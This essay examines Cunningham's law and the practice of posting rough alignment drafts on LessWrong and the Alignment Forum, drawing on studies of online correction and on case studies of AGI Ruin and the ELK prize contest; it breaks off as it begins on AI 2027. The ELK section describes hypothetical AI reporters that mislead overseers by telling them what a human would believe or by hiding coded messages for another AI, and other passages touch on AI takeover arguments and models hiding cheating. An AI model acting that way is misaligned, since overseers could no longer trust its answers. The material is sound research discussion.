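# Cunningham's law and posting rough drafts early on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

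## The saying, the two forums and the argument for posting early

Cunningham's law is the saying that the best way to get a right answer online is to post a wrong one. It is named after Ward Cunningham, the American programmer who built the first wiki, a website whose readers can edit its pages. People mostly quote the law as a joke about pedants, but it also contains serious advice. Someone unsure of an answer may learn more from posting a best attempt and letting strangers criticize it than from asking a question or polishing the attempt in private for months.

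The advice has an obvious use in AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Much of this work first appears on LessWrong, a public discussion site on reasoning and AI, and on the Alignment Forum, a restricted-membership site for alignment research whose posts also appear on LessWrong. The law doesn't appear in either site's guide for newcomers, so treating early posting there as an application of it is an interpretation.

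### A law its namesake disowns

In May 2010 Schott's Vocab, a New York Times blog about words, invited readers to coin new laws in the style of Murphy's law. Steven McGeady, a former Intel executive, replied in the comments that the best way to get a right answer online "is not to ask a question, but to post the wrong answer". He named the law after Cunningham, a former colleague at the electronics company Tektronix. McGeady wrote that Cunningham had given him this advice in the early 1980s about what later became Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web.

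That comment was the phrase's first appearance online, according to Today I Found Out's *Who was Cunningham of Cunningham's Law?* (2014). In an October 2015 video titled *Not Cunningham's Law*, Cunningham said that he "never suggested asking questions by posting wrong answers" and called the saying a "misquote that disproves itself by propagating through the internet".

The two men remember the conversation differently some thirty years later, and nobody outside it can settle who is right. But Cunningham's joke has a point. If the attribution is wrong, then a wrong answer stood in public for five years before the person best placed to correct it did so, and people kept using the name even after the correction.

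Cunningham's interviews show that he favoured publishing incomplete work, which only loosely resembles the law. He launched the first wiki in 1995 for a group of programmers who were collaborating badly by email. He recalled in PRI's *Wiki technology changed internet communications* (2013) that he wanted people to be able to write what they knew, aware that it was incomplete, so he let them link to pages that nobody had written yet. Collaborators usually review a text repeatedly before publishing it, but on a wiki, he told gihyo.jp's *Software Designers*, they publish first and review afterwards, which keeps things moving. He also thought this reduced people's fear, because they try more when they can easily back out of a mistake.

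Cunningham explained the reasoning in a 2003 conversation with the programmer and writer Bill Venners. When he wanted to do A in a design argument and a colleague wanted to do B, he had learned to let the colleague do B, since the team could correct a mistake later and would learn something from making it. Venners asked whether the team then went back to A or on to C. "Usually it turns out to be C," Cunningham answered. This idea is more ambitious than the law, because neither colleague has the right answer at the start, while the law assumes that somebody already has it and will offer it in response to a wrong one.

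*Why I don't edit wikis and why you don't either* (2014) reports his later view that wikis push people towards immediate consensus before they have had time to develop their own ideas.

### How the two sites work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a forum about human rationality. Anyone can open an account, but moderators read every newcomer's first post and first comment before it goes live. The guide for new users says that the standard is higher for newcomers who write about AI, and that rejected submissions go on a public page without the user's name. It also suggests the open threads as an easier place to start, where a newcomer can describe an idea and ask whether the site already has anything on it.

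Readers vote on posts and comments, and their votes add up to a score called karma. Users whose own posts and comments have earned more karma cast stronger votes. The front page ranks posts by both karma and recency, so posts that readers like stay visible longer. Comments also have a separate agreement vote, so readers can upvote a good argument even if they reject its conclusion. The guide advises readers to use the main vote to upvote what they want to see more of. It also says the community will applaud anyone who admits a mistake by saying "oops".

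The LessWrong team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 and runs it on the same code and database, but with much tighter rules. The AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, from a 2021 set of questions and answers, puts the number of members at about 50 to 100. Members can post and comment without review and can promote other people's work from LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify for membership. The application form, reproduced in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, states that the site takes "very few new members" and directs visitors to LessWrong instead. Non-members can still submit. A notice on the AI Alignment Forum promises them a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation for a refusal, and the submission appears on LessWrong at once regardless of the decision. Nearly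 everyone who wants to post early therefore does so on LessWrong, and their post may then be promoted to the Alignment Forum.

The same questions and answers come close to recommending it. They advise newcomers to do some introductory reading, then start writing up their thoughts and sharing them on LessWrong for feedback. A thought belongs on the AI Alignment Forum if a person would bring it up at a research workshop or with a colleague in the lab, and plenty of half-formed ideas pass that test. But the Forum also aims for higher standards of quality than LessWrong and vets both submissions and members heavily, which is in tension with welcoming half-formed ideas.

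One large difference from a wiki is that on both forums only the author can change a post, so readers comment underneath and the author has to make any corrections. Cunningham disliked this arrangement on the message boards that came before the wiki. In an interview reprinted in WackoWiki's *Ward Cunningham*, he recalled that a writer would come back to find only "tedious complaining", often about spelling, because other people could add to a text but could not fix it. On a wiki, somebody else quietly fixes the spelling, and the writer notices the one good sentence that another person added.

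### Three acts under one saying

The law's wording conflates three kinds of post: a known falsehood, a sincere guess and an unfinished draft. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether punishing an AI model for visible cheating teaches it to hide its cheating. She could post a known falsehood by announcing that it never does, while believing otherwise, in the hope of provoking an expert to correct her. She could post a sincere guess by writing that she thinks it does and giving her reason, a claim definite enough to be wrong. Or she could post her notes as an unfinished draft, with a term undefined and a gap in the middle of the argument. The draft may contain no errors and still need a lot of help.

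Cunningham's law, taken literally, is advice to post a known falsehood, which is not the practice discussed here. Posting a known falsehood misleads readers who know less than the expert, and they lose trust in the author once they find out. It also hides what the author really thinks, so the expert corrects a position that nobody holds and doesn't address the author's actual confusion.

Guesses and drafts are both honest, but writers invite readers to contradict a guess and to complete a draft. Lamb (2004) observed something similar to drafting on early wikis, where writers might leave gaps on purpose in the hope that somebody else would fill them. Posts on the forums usually mix guess and draft. The argument for posting early is an argument for rough posts, meaning sincere posts whose authors say, often in a label at the top, or plainly show that the ideas or the writing are unfinished.

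### The chain

For a rough post to improve its author's ideas in the way the law promises, several things have to happen in order:

1. A reader who knows better sees the post.
2. That reader notices the error.
3. The reader bothers to reply.
4. The author recognises the reply as a good correction.
5. The author acts on it.

A public forum helps most with the step that depends on readers, which is spotting an error and replying. Let *p* be the chance that any one reader sees the post, spots the error and replies. If *n* readers behave independently, the chance of at least one correction is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With enough readers, a correction is likely even when *p* is tiny. If *p* is 1%, ten readers give roughly a 10% chance of a correction, and a hundred readers give 63%. This is the best argument for posting in public rather than emailing two friends, who would each need to be far more attentive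 than the average stranger to give the same chance.

However, the formula overestimates how well a forum corrects errors, because it treats readers as independent. If they have all absorbed the same assumptions from the site, the hundredth reader is as likely as the first to miss an error in those assumptions. Each reader may also suppose that someone else will reply. Even when someone does reply, the author must recognise a good correction and act on it, and having more readers doesn't make that more likely. If the author does so only half the time, the 63% falls to about 32%.

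According to the law, a wrong answer is also supposed to work better than a question, and there are decent reasons why it might. To answer an open question, a reader has to produce a whole answer, decide how much background to give and guess what the asker already knows. A reader responding to a definite claim can skip that work, and if the claim is general, a single counterexample can refute it. Cunningham described something similar in *Exploring with Wiki*, an earlier part of the same conversation with Venners (2003). He said that many people have one paragraph's worth of an idea, which is too little for an article with an introduction and a conclusion. But when they read someone else's text and think "Yeah, but...", the text supplies the context and they only need to write the paragraph. He thought that discussion groups drew out the same kind of reply and then lost it, because people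 forgot earlier discussions and repeated them. LessWrong does a little better here, since comments stay attached to the post that provoked them.

Cunningham made another remark to Venners that may matter more for alignment. He said a wiki works best for a question that "you can't easily pose", where nobody knows in advance what they need to find out. A researcher in that position cannot follow the usual advice to just ask, and writing a confused draft may be the only way to raise the question.

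People also enjoy correcting others. Today I Found Out attributes this to the rush of hormones that comes with winning an argument. If that is true, it explains why people reply, but it gives no reason to think they reply about what is important. The article's own comment section is an example. In response to a joke in the article that the knee bone is connected to the thigh bone, one commenter objects that the knee is a joint, and another asks whether the kneecap is not a bone. Small errors are easy to spot and safe to mention, and a rough post has a lot of them, so an author could collect a dozen corrections and still have the central mistake intact.

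### When nobody replies

Often a post gets no response. In August 2000 Bryan Warnock explained on a mailing list for developers of the Perl programming language why this is so hard to interpret, and the problem is now called Warnock's dilemma. The post may be correct and complete, leaving nothing to add. It may be such nonsense that nobody wants to spend effort on a reply. Perhaps nobody read it, or readers did not understand it and did not like to ask, or they understood it and did not care.

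An author who believes in Cunningham's law will be tempted to infer that a post nobody has corrected is probably right. The strength of that inference depends on how reliably readers correct errors. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being wrong and, for simplicity, that nobody objects to correct claims. If readers correct 90% of errors, silence lowers the chance of error from 50% to about 9%. If they correct 20%, silence lowers it only to about 44%. Experiments and large records of online behaviour give some idea of the real rates.

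Karma helps somewhat in working out why a post got no comments, since many votes show that it at least found readers. But readers can vote to see more of something without having checked the argument. Some online writers respond to silence by being more provocative, which again comes close to bait.

### Why alignment is a hard case

The law works best where a correction is easy to verify. If someone gives the wrong date for a battle, the first reader with a reference book can settle the matter, and the author will know it is settled. Corrections are nearly as easy to verify in programming. Cunningham could let a colleague build B because the team could run tests to find out whether it had broken anything. He told Venners that prose has no such tests. When he cut a sentence on a wiki because its meaning seemed obvious, he couldn't run a test to find out whether he was right.

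Much of alignment is prose in this sense. The AI Alignment Forum describes the field as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers do not yet agree on what the problems are or what would count as solving them, and even the field's difficulty is "unagreed upon". Suppose a rough post argues that a training method which works on today's models will keep working on far more capable ones. One commenter replies that it obviously will not, and another that the first commenter has misunderstood the method. The author has no agreed way to tell which reply is right. Votes show which one the site's readers prefer, but those are largely the people whose assumptions may be wrong.

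*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, a LessWrong post, describes how trial and error can fail when people don't see what went wrong. In its example, a manager tracks the number of error messages, and the developers respond by making the software fail silently. The number falls while the customers' experience gets worse. The post criticises a method of training AI systems on human judgements of whether their behaviour looks good, but the same concern applies to arguments. An author who revises a post until the objections stop may have fixed its faults or made them harder to see.

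In parts of many alignment posts, the author can tell a good correction from a bad one because readers can check a proof, rerun an experiment or link to an earlier post that made the same argument. Corrections are hardest to judge when they concern systems that nobody has built yet, because a confident correction may be one more guess.

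## What experiments and large records show about errors and corrections

Hardly anyone has tested Cunningham's law in an experiment. 嶋田 (2026) did so with people who had played, coached or refereed football. The study was a master's thesis at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, titled *深い知識の引出し実現に向けた質問への誤情報混入効果に関する研究* (roughly, "the effect of mixing misinformation into questions to draw out deep knowledge"). 嶋田 proposed that experts who read something false feel an uncomfortable clash with what they know, and relieve it by explaining the truth in detail.

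### Football questions with mistakes in them

嶋田 hired respondents through a crowdsourcing site and had answers from 98 people after removing duplicates and junk. Each person answered ten questions in writing, and each question opened with a statement about a rule or tactic, then asked for advice that depended on it. Five of the statements were true and five were false, and a second version of the questionnaire swapped which were which. One false statement was that offside depends on where a player stands when receiving the ball. It actually depends on where the player stands when a teammate plays it. Half of the errors were plausible, like this one, and the others were absurd, such as the claim that a shoulder push is a foul because it disturbs the aura.

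The errors did not reliably make answers longer (F = 2.23, p = 0.136). If errors had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear about 14% of the time. Differences in how much each person tends to write accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in length that the questions and errors did not explain.

Only the offside question drew significantly longer answers when its premise was false, about 90 characters compared with 65. Respondents answered it first, when they were fresh. The two versions also asked for different advice, one about receiving the ball and the other about passing it, so the false premise may not explain the whole gap.

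What people did with the errors is more informative than how much they wrote. The 490 answers to false-premise questions, five from each respondent, divide like this:

| What the respondent did | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not report noticing the error | 87 | 18% |
| Noticed it and corrected it openly | 57 | 12% |
| Noticed it and corrected it implicitly, by rephrasing or adding conditions | 84 | 17% |
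| Noticed it and avoided it, giving only the right rule or general advice | 147 | 30% |
| Noticed it and answered as if it were true | 112 | 23% |
| Noticed it and wrote something irrelevant | 3 | 1% |

Most people who saw a mistake therefore let it stand. Some of those who went along with a mistake may have noticed it only after answering, because the questionnaire didn't ask about errors until then. But interviews from two small pilot studies suggest that silence was often deliberate. One former player muttered "that's wrong" while typing an answer that didn't mention the problem. Others wondered whether the rules had changed since they stopped playing, a worry familiar to researchers reading about a neighbouring field.

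Absurd errors did not draw more corrections than other errors. When respondents sensed that a statement was wrong, they openly corrected it in 10% to 16% of cases, whatever the kind of error. They accepted absurd claims about tactics more often than any other kind.

People who did correct an error wrote more than average, and 嶋田 takes this as a sign that errors can lead to richer answers if they get people to engage with the premise. That may be so, but the correction itself adds words, and people who write at length anyway may also be more likely to correct errors. Length is also a poor proxy for information. The respondents were paid and had no audience to impress. Every prompt was a question, so the experiment compared questions with false premises to questions with true ones, whereas Cunningham's law compares asking a question to stating a wrong answer.

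### From one reader to a hundred

In the thesis, respondents corrected the premise, openly or implicitly, in 141 of 490 answers, about 29%. If each reader independently had that chance of replying with a correction, the chance of getting at least one would be 29% with one reader, 82% with five and 97% with ten.

Those figures are generous for a forum. 嶋田's respondents had to read every question and write a reply, while most people who open a LessWrong post can leave without commenting. A footballer can also spot a mistake about offside more easily than anyone can spot a bad assumption about future AI systems. Other differences make corrections more likely on a forum, where readers choose posts that interest them, other people see and vote on their corrections, and the author may have asked for criticism.

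Suppose that one forum reader in ten replies, and that those who reply correct errors as often as the footballers did. Each reader then has a 2.9% chance of correcting an error. The chance that at least one reader corrects it is 25% with ten readers and 95% with a hundred. If nobody objects to correct claims, a claim with a 50% chance of being wrong still has about a 43% chance of being wrong after ten such readers say nothing.

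Correction rates also varied by error, so ten readers are a much better safeguard against some mistakes than others. Respondents who sensed something wrong corrected the statement about watching only the ball about 45% of the time, but the one about throw-ins only about 20% of the time.

### Who contradicts a stranger

People may be less willing to contradict each other than Cunningham's law suggests. Vithanage, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Social Correction on Social Media*, showed 150 Australian undergraduates twenty tweets each, half true and half false. The students judged each claim, rated their confidence, wrote a comment agreeing or disagreeing, and then said whether they would post it. They would have posted agreement with 25.67% of the claims they thought true and disagreement with 21.39% of those they thought false.

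These are stated intentions from people who had already written the comment, and the researchers had picked tweets that other students said they would comment on, so real rates are probably lower.

The students' disputes were more reliable than their endorsements. About 79% of the disputes they would have posted were about false claims, while 68% of the endorsements were about true ones. A rough estimate from those percentages is that false tweets, shown about 1,420 times, drew about 255 disputes and 109 endorsements. A student who saw a false tweet therefore had about an 18% chance of disputing it, and three in ten of the comments on false tweets agreed with them. An author who sided with the majority of comments would usually be right, but one who trusted every objection would be wrong about a fifth of the time.

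Students were also more confident in the disputes they would post (an average of 78 out of 100) than in the endorsements they would post (71). Their confidence in disputes they would keep to themselves averaged 59. Vithanage and colleagues attribute this to reputation, since wrongly accusing someone of spreading falsehoods looks worse than wrongly agreeing with them. They did not measure worries about reputation, so this remains a guess, though a reasonable one. If it is right, an author who openly asks for objections should get more from people who are only fairly sure, including some good ones.

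In The Outline's *I spent a week being wrong online*, the journalist Kevin Donnellan describes posting deliberate errors on several social networks. He got plenty of corrections, but they came in forums where people would also have answered a plain question.

### Novices and experts on Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a much larger record of how people respond to flawed work. Gorbatai (2012), in *Social Structure and Mechanisms of Collective Production*, assembled about 187 million edits to the English edition and ran her statistical models on a random 1% of the articles. She counted anyone with fewer than 100 edits as a novice and everyone else as an expert, so an expert here knows how Wikipedia works but may know little about the article's subject.

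*The Paradox of Novice Contributions to Collective Production* (Gorbatai, 2014) found that novice edits were associated with lower article quality and expert edits with higher quality. But when novices edited an article more in one half-month, experts edited it more in the next. The effect was modest. In models that compare each article with itself over time, a one-unit rise in the logarithm of novice edits was associated with about 6% more expert edits. Gorbatai called this a paradox because novices lower an article's quality but also attract the experts who improve it.

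This looks like Cunningham's law on a large scale, if errors drew the experts in. Gorbatai thinks activity drew them. In her view, experts could not see how many people read an article, so they took a novice's edit as a sign that somebody cared about it. Her models fit that explanation, since page views made no difference to expert editing once she took novice edits into account. She also measured expert edits in the following half-month, because experts usually erase bad edits quickly and their later work is less likely to be just cleanup.

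Her edit counts do not distinguish blunders from well-placed commas, and her interviews with 35 experienced editors gave mixed evidence. One editor looked first at articles that occasional editors had changed, because many such editors do not add good content. Another was pleased when strangers fixed typos, since it showed that people were reading closely. In that case a novice had corrected an expert's mistake, the reverse of Cunningham's law. A Digitopoly blogger who discussed an early version of the paper suspected that experts were annoyed and defending their turf.

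The records don't show which of these explanations is right. If experts come because mistakes annoy them, errors in a post help attract them, but if they come because a novice has shown interest in a neglected subject, a careful post about an open problem should attract them just as well, and any errors in it would only do harm.

### Errors that nobody is looking for

Mistakes on Wikipedia can also stay in public view for years. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, traced 1,181 citations of retracted papers. In 845 cases, an editor had cited the paper before its retraction, or afterwards without a warning in the text. Editors had not corrected 32.9% of these by October 2024. The median time to correction was 1,344 days, more than three and a half years.

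Retractions are public and are among the clearest corrections in science, but few editors go back to check old references. Extra readers help very little when each one has almost no chance of catching an error. Having more editors on a page made no significant difference to how quickly one of them fixed a citation to a retracted paper.

Pointing out the problem did seem to help. If the article described a paper as disputed when an editor first cited it, editors later corrected the citation at 1.63 times the usual rate. After a bot flagged the retraction in the list of references, the rate was 2.34 times as high. Only about 5% of the citations carried an early sign of dispute, and those papers may have had more critics watching them anyway, so the mark may not explain the whole increase. Still, an author can do something similar by telling readers which step of an argument looks weakest, which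 shows them where to look in a way that a general apology for roughness doesn't.

Editors were slower to correct citations of papers that other scientists had cited heavily. Shi and colleagues suspect that people hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative.

### Whether the challenged person comes back

Even a good correction helps only if the author acts on it. In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in five Reddit communities, mainly to compare them with Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and reply to each other. They found challenges by searching comments for phrases such as "source?" and "that's wrong". On Reddit, 58.8% of challenges drew a reply from somebody, and the person challenged returned after 40.9% of them. On Moltbook, only 1.2% of challenged agents came back.

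The measured rate at which the Redditors repaired what they had said depends heavily on the counting method. A search for phrases such as "I meant" and "you're right" in direct replies found repairs after 2.6% of challenges. Two AI models used to classify a sample of 500 exchanges gave rates of 22.2% and 47.4%. The higher rate fell to 34.4% when Zhang and colleagues counted only repairs that the challenged person returned to make.

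Repair here includes clarifying a claim or giving evidence for it, so even the lowest figure doesn't measure how often people changed their minds. The counts also miss anyone who read a challenge, saw that it was right and said nothing. People came back only 6.1 percentage points more often after a challenge than after an ordinary reply at a similar depth in the same thread, so being challenged accounts for only a small part of the returns.

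All of these challenges were to comments, many of them probably written quickly and forgotten. Someone who has written a draft and asked for criticism has more reason to return. About half of challenged commenters returned in the philosophy and computer-building communities, compared with about a third in the science community. Still, these figures show why a count of replies is a bad measure of learning, since a thread can contain an excellent correction that the person corrected never answers.

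### When the wrong answer is convincing

Anchoring is the tendency of a first answer to influence later judgments, even when that answer is wrong. A rough post gives every reader a first answer, including those who leave before anyone corrects it.

In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016) gave 52 students at the University of Auckland five questions, each with one right answer, one wrong answer and the option "I am not sure". The students answered each question ten times. Between rounds they saw how many of the people connected to them had chosen each option, but they could not discuss their reasons. A right answer earned ten tokens, "I am not sure" earned six and a wrong answer earned none, so students could expect to earn more by choosing an answer only if they were more than 60% confident in it.

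This let the researchers separate a question's difficulty from its trickiness, which people often confuse. Difficulty is *I* + *U*, where *I* is the share of students who answered wrongly in the first round and *U* is the share who said they were unsure. Trickiness is *I* alone. People are unsure of the answer to a hard question about an obscure fact, but confidently wrong about a tricky one. One of the tricky questions was a well-known puzzle: if five machines make five widgets in five minutes, how long do a hundred machines take to make a hundred? Many people say a hundred minutes, but the answer is five.

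Students who started with the right answer stayed right about 90% of the time. About half of those who began unsure had the right answer by the tenth round, compared with only about a quarter of those who began with the wrong answer. On tricky questions, seeing other people's answers could make matters worse because a compelling wrong answer spread through the group, even when a student could have solved the puzzle by logic alone.

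The experimenters didn't plant a first answer, so this experiment doesn't measure anchoring directly. The students who began wrong may also have differed from those who began unsure, or have faced trickier questions. The students saw numbers without reasons, which is more like seeing the votes on a post than reading its comments. Earlier research on math and logic problems found that one person with the right answer can often persuade a group if they can demonstrate that it's right. A comment that contains a proof has that advantage over one that offers only a competing hunch.

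Readers of a rough post can protect themselves a little by forming their own view before they look at its score. They should be most careful when a claim seems obviously right, because the wrong answer to a tricky question seems that way too, and a hundred upvotes may only show that other readers had the same impression.

If an author makes a definite claim that is persuasive but wrong, some readers will come away believing it. Authors can reduce that risk by stating the claim precisely while expressing only modest confidence in it. For example, writing "I think this training method will fail, I'm about 60% sure, and the third step is the one I doubt" gives readers something specific to criticize and a reason to start out undecided.

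## Alignment posts published early and the replies they drew

Authors who post rough work on alignment give several reasons, few of which depend on readers finding mistakes. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, started a LessWrong series called *Alignment Stream of Thought* for thoughts that were "rough and in-progress". He had been holding back interesting ideas because he hadn't fully worked them out, and he found that writing and posting often helped him make progress. He gave his "epistemic status" as "statements dreamed up by the utterly Deranged". LessWrong authors often put an epistemic status at the top of a post to tell readers how confident they are and how much work they did.

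Another author, crediting Gao, started a second *Alignment Stream of Thought* for ideas that might be interesting or "wrong in interesting ways". The author had been spending far too long editing, much of it "staring at a screen frowning at framings", and hoped the series would let them post small ideas and iterate on them quickly. The idea of being "wrong in interesting ways" is close to Cunningham's law, because an interesting mistake is mostly useful if somebody notices it. Posting early also saves time and clarifies thinking, even if nobody comments.

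Publish-first writing depends on readers even less. The author publishes a post during the first writing session and finishes or edits it later, to escape the perfectionism that stops some people from publishing anything. This works as soon as the post is up, so a forum could fill with drafts that satisfy their authors' goals without anyone correcting them. To find out whether corrections happen, we have to look at what readers found in particular posts and what the authors changed.

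### AGI Ruin

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points about why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would probably kill everyone. After several failed attempts to write a well-organized version, he posted "a poorly organized list of individual rants" because "the alternative was publishing nothing".

Only the writing in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" was rough. Yudkowsky had worked on the subject for about two decades and stated most of his points with great confidence. In point 41 he conceded that some of his analysis was bound to be mistaken. But he added, discouragingly for potential critics, that noticing and fixing the flaws took the same ability as writing the list from scratch, which apparently nobody else had done.

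People criticized it anyway, and well over a hundred later posts and comments link to it. The highest-scoring of these is *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) by Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, at the time. Christiano listed 19 agreements and 27 disagreements in what he called "the same rambling style", and stated most of the disagreements without argument.

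Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on a lot, including that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. One of their main disagreements was about trial and error. Yudkowsky argued that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", because a failure with a sufficiently dangerous system would leave nobody to try again. Christiano accepted this but thought Yudkowsky repeatedly went further and claimed that people can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures.

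Yudkowsky had actually allowed that weaker systems could supply "all sorts of information", but he argued that many of the worst problems would first appear in systems that were already dangerous. So the two disagree about how much of what researchers learn from weak systems will still hold for much stronger ones. Nobody could look up the answer in 2022, and Christiano's reply could not settle it.

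Paul Christiano's broader complaint was that Yudkowsky made "confident assertions that are much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". He offered to make predictions on any question where Yudkowsky thought his own intuitions would do better, which would have given them something to check.

The clearest correction in the exchange was to Christiano's own post. He had written that AI systems would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before they needed superhuman understanding of much of the world. A commenter who agreed with almost everything else objected that this was a high bar. Christiano replied, "I agree that my claim is incorrect", and the post now shows the phrase as retracted. He kept a weaker claim, that AI might contribute a lot compared with humans. Cunningham's law worked about as well as it can here, with a definite claim, a short objection and a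 visible change. The pair's broad agreement probably helped them isolate the one disputed phrase.

Yudkowsky's list had no correction notes as of August 2026. He may have changed his mind about some points without editing the post, but a new reader can't tell from the list which points its critics have weakened.

Another commenter had privately written down disagreements with *AGI Ruin* when it came out, and compared them with Christiano's only after he had published his. Eleven points appeared on both lists. Because the commenter's list came first, the overlap is some evidence that the objections were good, though both people worked from similar assumptions and could have made the same mistake. Yudkowsky replied "Why privately?!" and wondered whether people were afraid to disagree in public until Christiano did. If so, more people disagree with confident posts than the comments show.

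One thread did narrow a disagreement. In point 19 Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows how to use rewards and sensory data to make an AI care about particular things in the world rather than only about what its sensors report. A commenter objected that human genes routinely produce something like this, since people reliably come to care about dogs and other people as well as their own sensations. Another replied that nobody chose those targets in advance, which an AI's designers need to do. The first commenter asked whether the missing piece was therefore a way to steer what an AI cares about, and the second said yes. They ended with a better question than either had started with, much as Cunningham said that a team choosing between A and B usually ends up with C.

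But the agreement didn't spread far. In April 2026 a LessWrong user called lc went through Yudkowsky's list again in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, and commenters were soon arguing about point 19. One said lc had misread it. Lc disagreed, but accepted that the section attacked a strawman and promised to remove it. Another commenter then argued that point 19 had been false all along.

They also argued about point 8, where Yudkowsky claimed that methods good at solving the problems we want an AI to solve readily generalize to problems we'd rather it not solve. Lc thought recent training had refuted this, because companies spend billions training for specific skills and those skills improve much faster than others. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that nobody can push one skill far without improving the rest. Lc suggested that someone at an AI company could help by saying how much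 of the gain from software engineering training carries over to other tasks. The companies have probably measured this, but they rarely discuss such measurements.

*AGI Ruin* brought lasting disagreement and a few small corrections, mostly of the people who replied. It also got people to write down views they had been keeping to themselves. *Christiano on agreement/disagreement with Yudkowsky*, a post that shared Christiano's reply on another forum, noted that it lacked Yudkowsky's "rhetorical oomph". The poster liked the oomph because it drew attention, but also felt a bit sad about it. The confidence that Christiano objected to may be a large part of why so many people replied.

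### The prize for eliciting latent knowledge

Criticism was much more productive in a contest that Christiano's organization, the Alignment Research Center, had run earlier in 2022. *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) asked for ways to elicit latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI to answer straightforward questions honestly when it knows the answer. For each training strategy it had thought of so far, the Center could describe a case where that strategy would fail.

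The Center's running example is a diamond in a room with a camera. One AI model, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show. Another, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on questions they can answer themselves.

Two very different reporters could do well in that training. One, which the Center calls a direct translator, reports what the predictor knows. The other, a human simulator, reports what a person watching the camera would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and puts up a screen showing a film of it in place, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it's safe. Training may well produce the human simulator if it is simpler and faster to run.

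Sam Marks, one of the winners, proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous. For example, the screen might go up faster in each of a series of thefts, taking one second, then half a second, then a quarter. The camera catches the screen going up in the first nine thefts, but misses it in the tenth because it goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost the same event, so a direct translator gives almost the same answers about both. A human simulator reports that the diamond is gone after each of the first nine thefts, then reports that it's there after the tenth.

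Training could therefore penalize a reporter for changing its answer a lot when the world has changed only a little. Measuring how much the world has changed is difficult. The obvious method is to compare the predictor's internal states. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are two of these states and *r*(*z*) is the reporter's numerical answer for state *z*, a simple penalty would grow with |*r*(*z*₁) − *r*(*z*₂)| / |*z*₁ − *z*₂|, the change in the answer divided by the change in the state.

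Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) gives a counterexample to penalizing a reporter for abrupt changes in its answers. Suppose the predictor represents the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes its internal state but reverses the meaning, so an honest reporter has to change its answer abruptly and is penalized more than the human simulator. Making the predictor use a smoother representation might fix this, but it's unclear whether one always exists. Even for a ball, a small change in momentum can lead to an abrupt change in position a few seconds later. The Center knew of no definition of continuity that avoided these problems.

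It answered other families of proposals in the same way:

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward reporters whose answers vary more | The reporter picks at random among the worlds that fit what the camera shows |
| Reward answers that help another AI | The reporter hides a code in its wording, or in its answers to questions that people can't check |
| Penalize the reporter for using many parts of the predictor | Working out what a person would believe sometimes takes fewer parts than working out the truth |
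| Train a series of reporters on gradually stronger predictors | The predictor develops a new way of predicting, and simulating a human is the easiest way to cover it |

Some contestants anticipated the hidden code and limited the reporter to short, mutually consistent answers. The Center replied that a reporter could still hide information in details that nothing else depends on, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Contestants could rule out obviously irrelevant questions, but whenever someone might have tampered with the camera, many relevant details would also be undetermined.

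In the first round of the ELK contest, 25 people sent in 30 proposals, and eight of them shared $70,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022). By the end, the Center had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. About 28% of the proposals won money, but none solved the problem. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample the Center had listed so far, so the Center usually had to come up with a new one.

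The contest worked well for contestants, who offered definite guesses to experts committed to judging them. One person posted two "hand-wavy 'stub' proposals" in the contest's LessWrong thread, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, to get the Center to explain why it had said that existing counterexamples probably covered them. The rough post was meant to attract a correction and did not present the ideas as better than they were.

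The Center gained less. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples new to it, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and it admitted that it had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. It listed sixteen individuals or teams as winners for the same basic strategy of making the reporter useful to another AI. The 197 proposals therefore amounted to far fewer than 197 independent attempts, and the formula's weakness is that it treats every reader as an independent chance of success. The Center also got plenty of answers without posting a wrong one, by asking an open question and offering a lot of money.

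Corrections were easier to judge here than in the argument over *AGI Ruin* because the Center had chosen a strict standard. It wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so one coherent story in which a method fails is enough to refute it, even if the story is unlikely. A method refuted this way might still work on real systems. The Center also wasn't sure that its counterexample to one winning strategy, compressing the predictor's state, was computationally feasible. It admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and somewhat inconsistent standards, and said it had no time to correct its mistakes.

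### The AI 2027 timelines model

AI 2027, by contrast, was a finished work when a team including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland published it in April 2025. This scenario of how AI might develop came with five research appendices and the code for the team's forecasts. Drafts had already circulated widely in private. The team offered to pay people who found mistakes.

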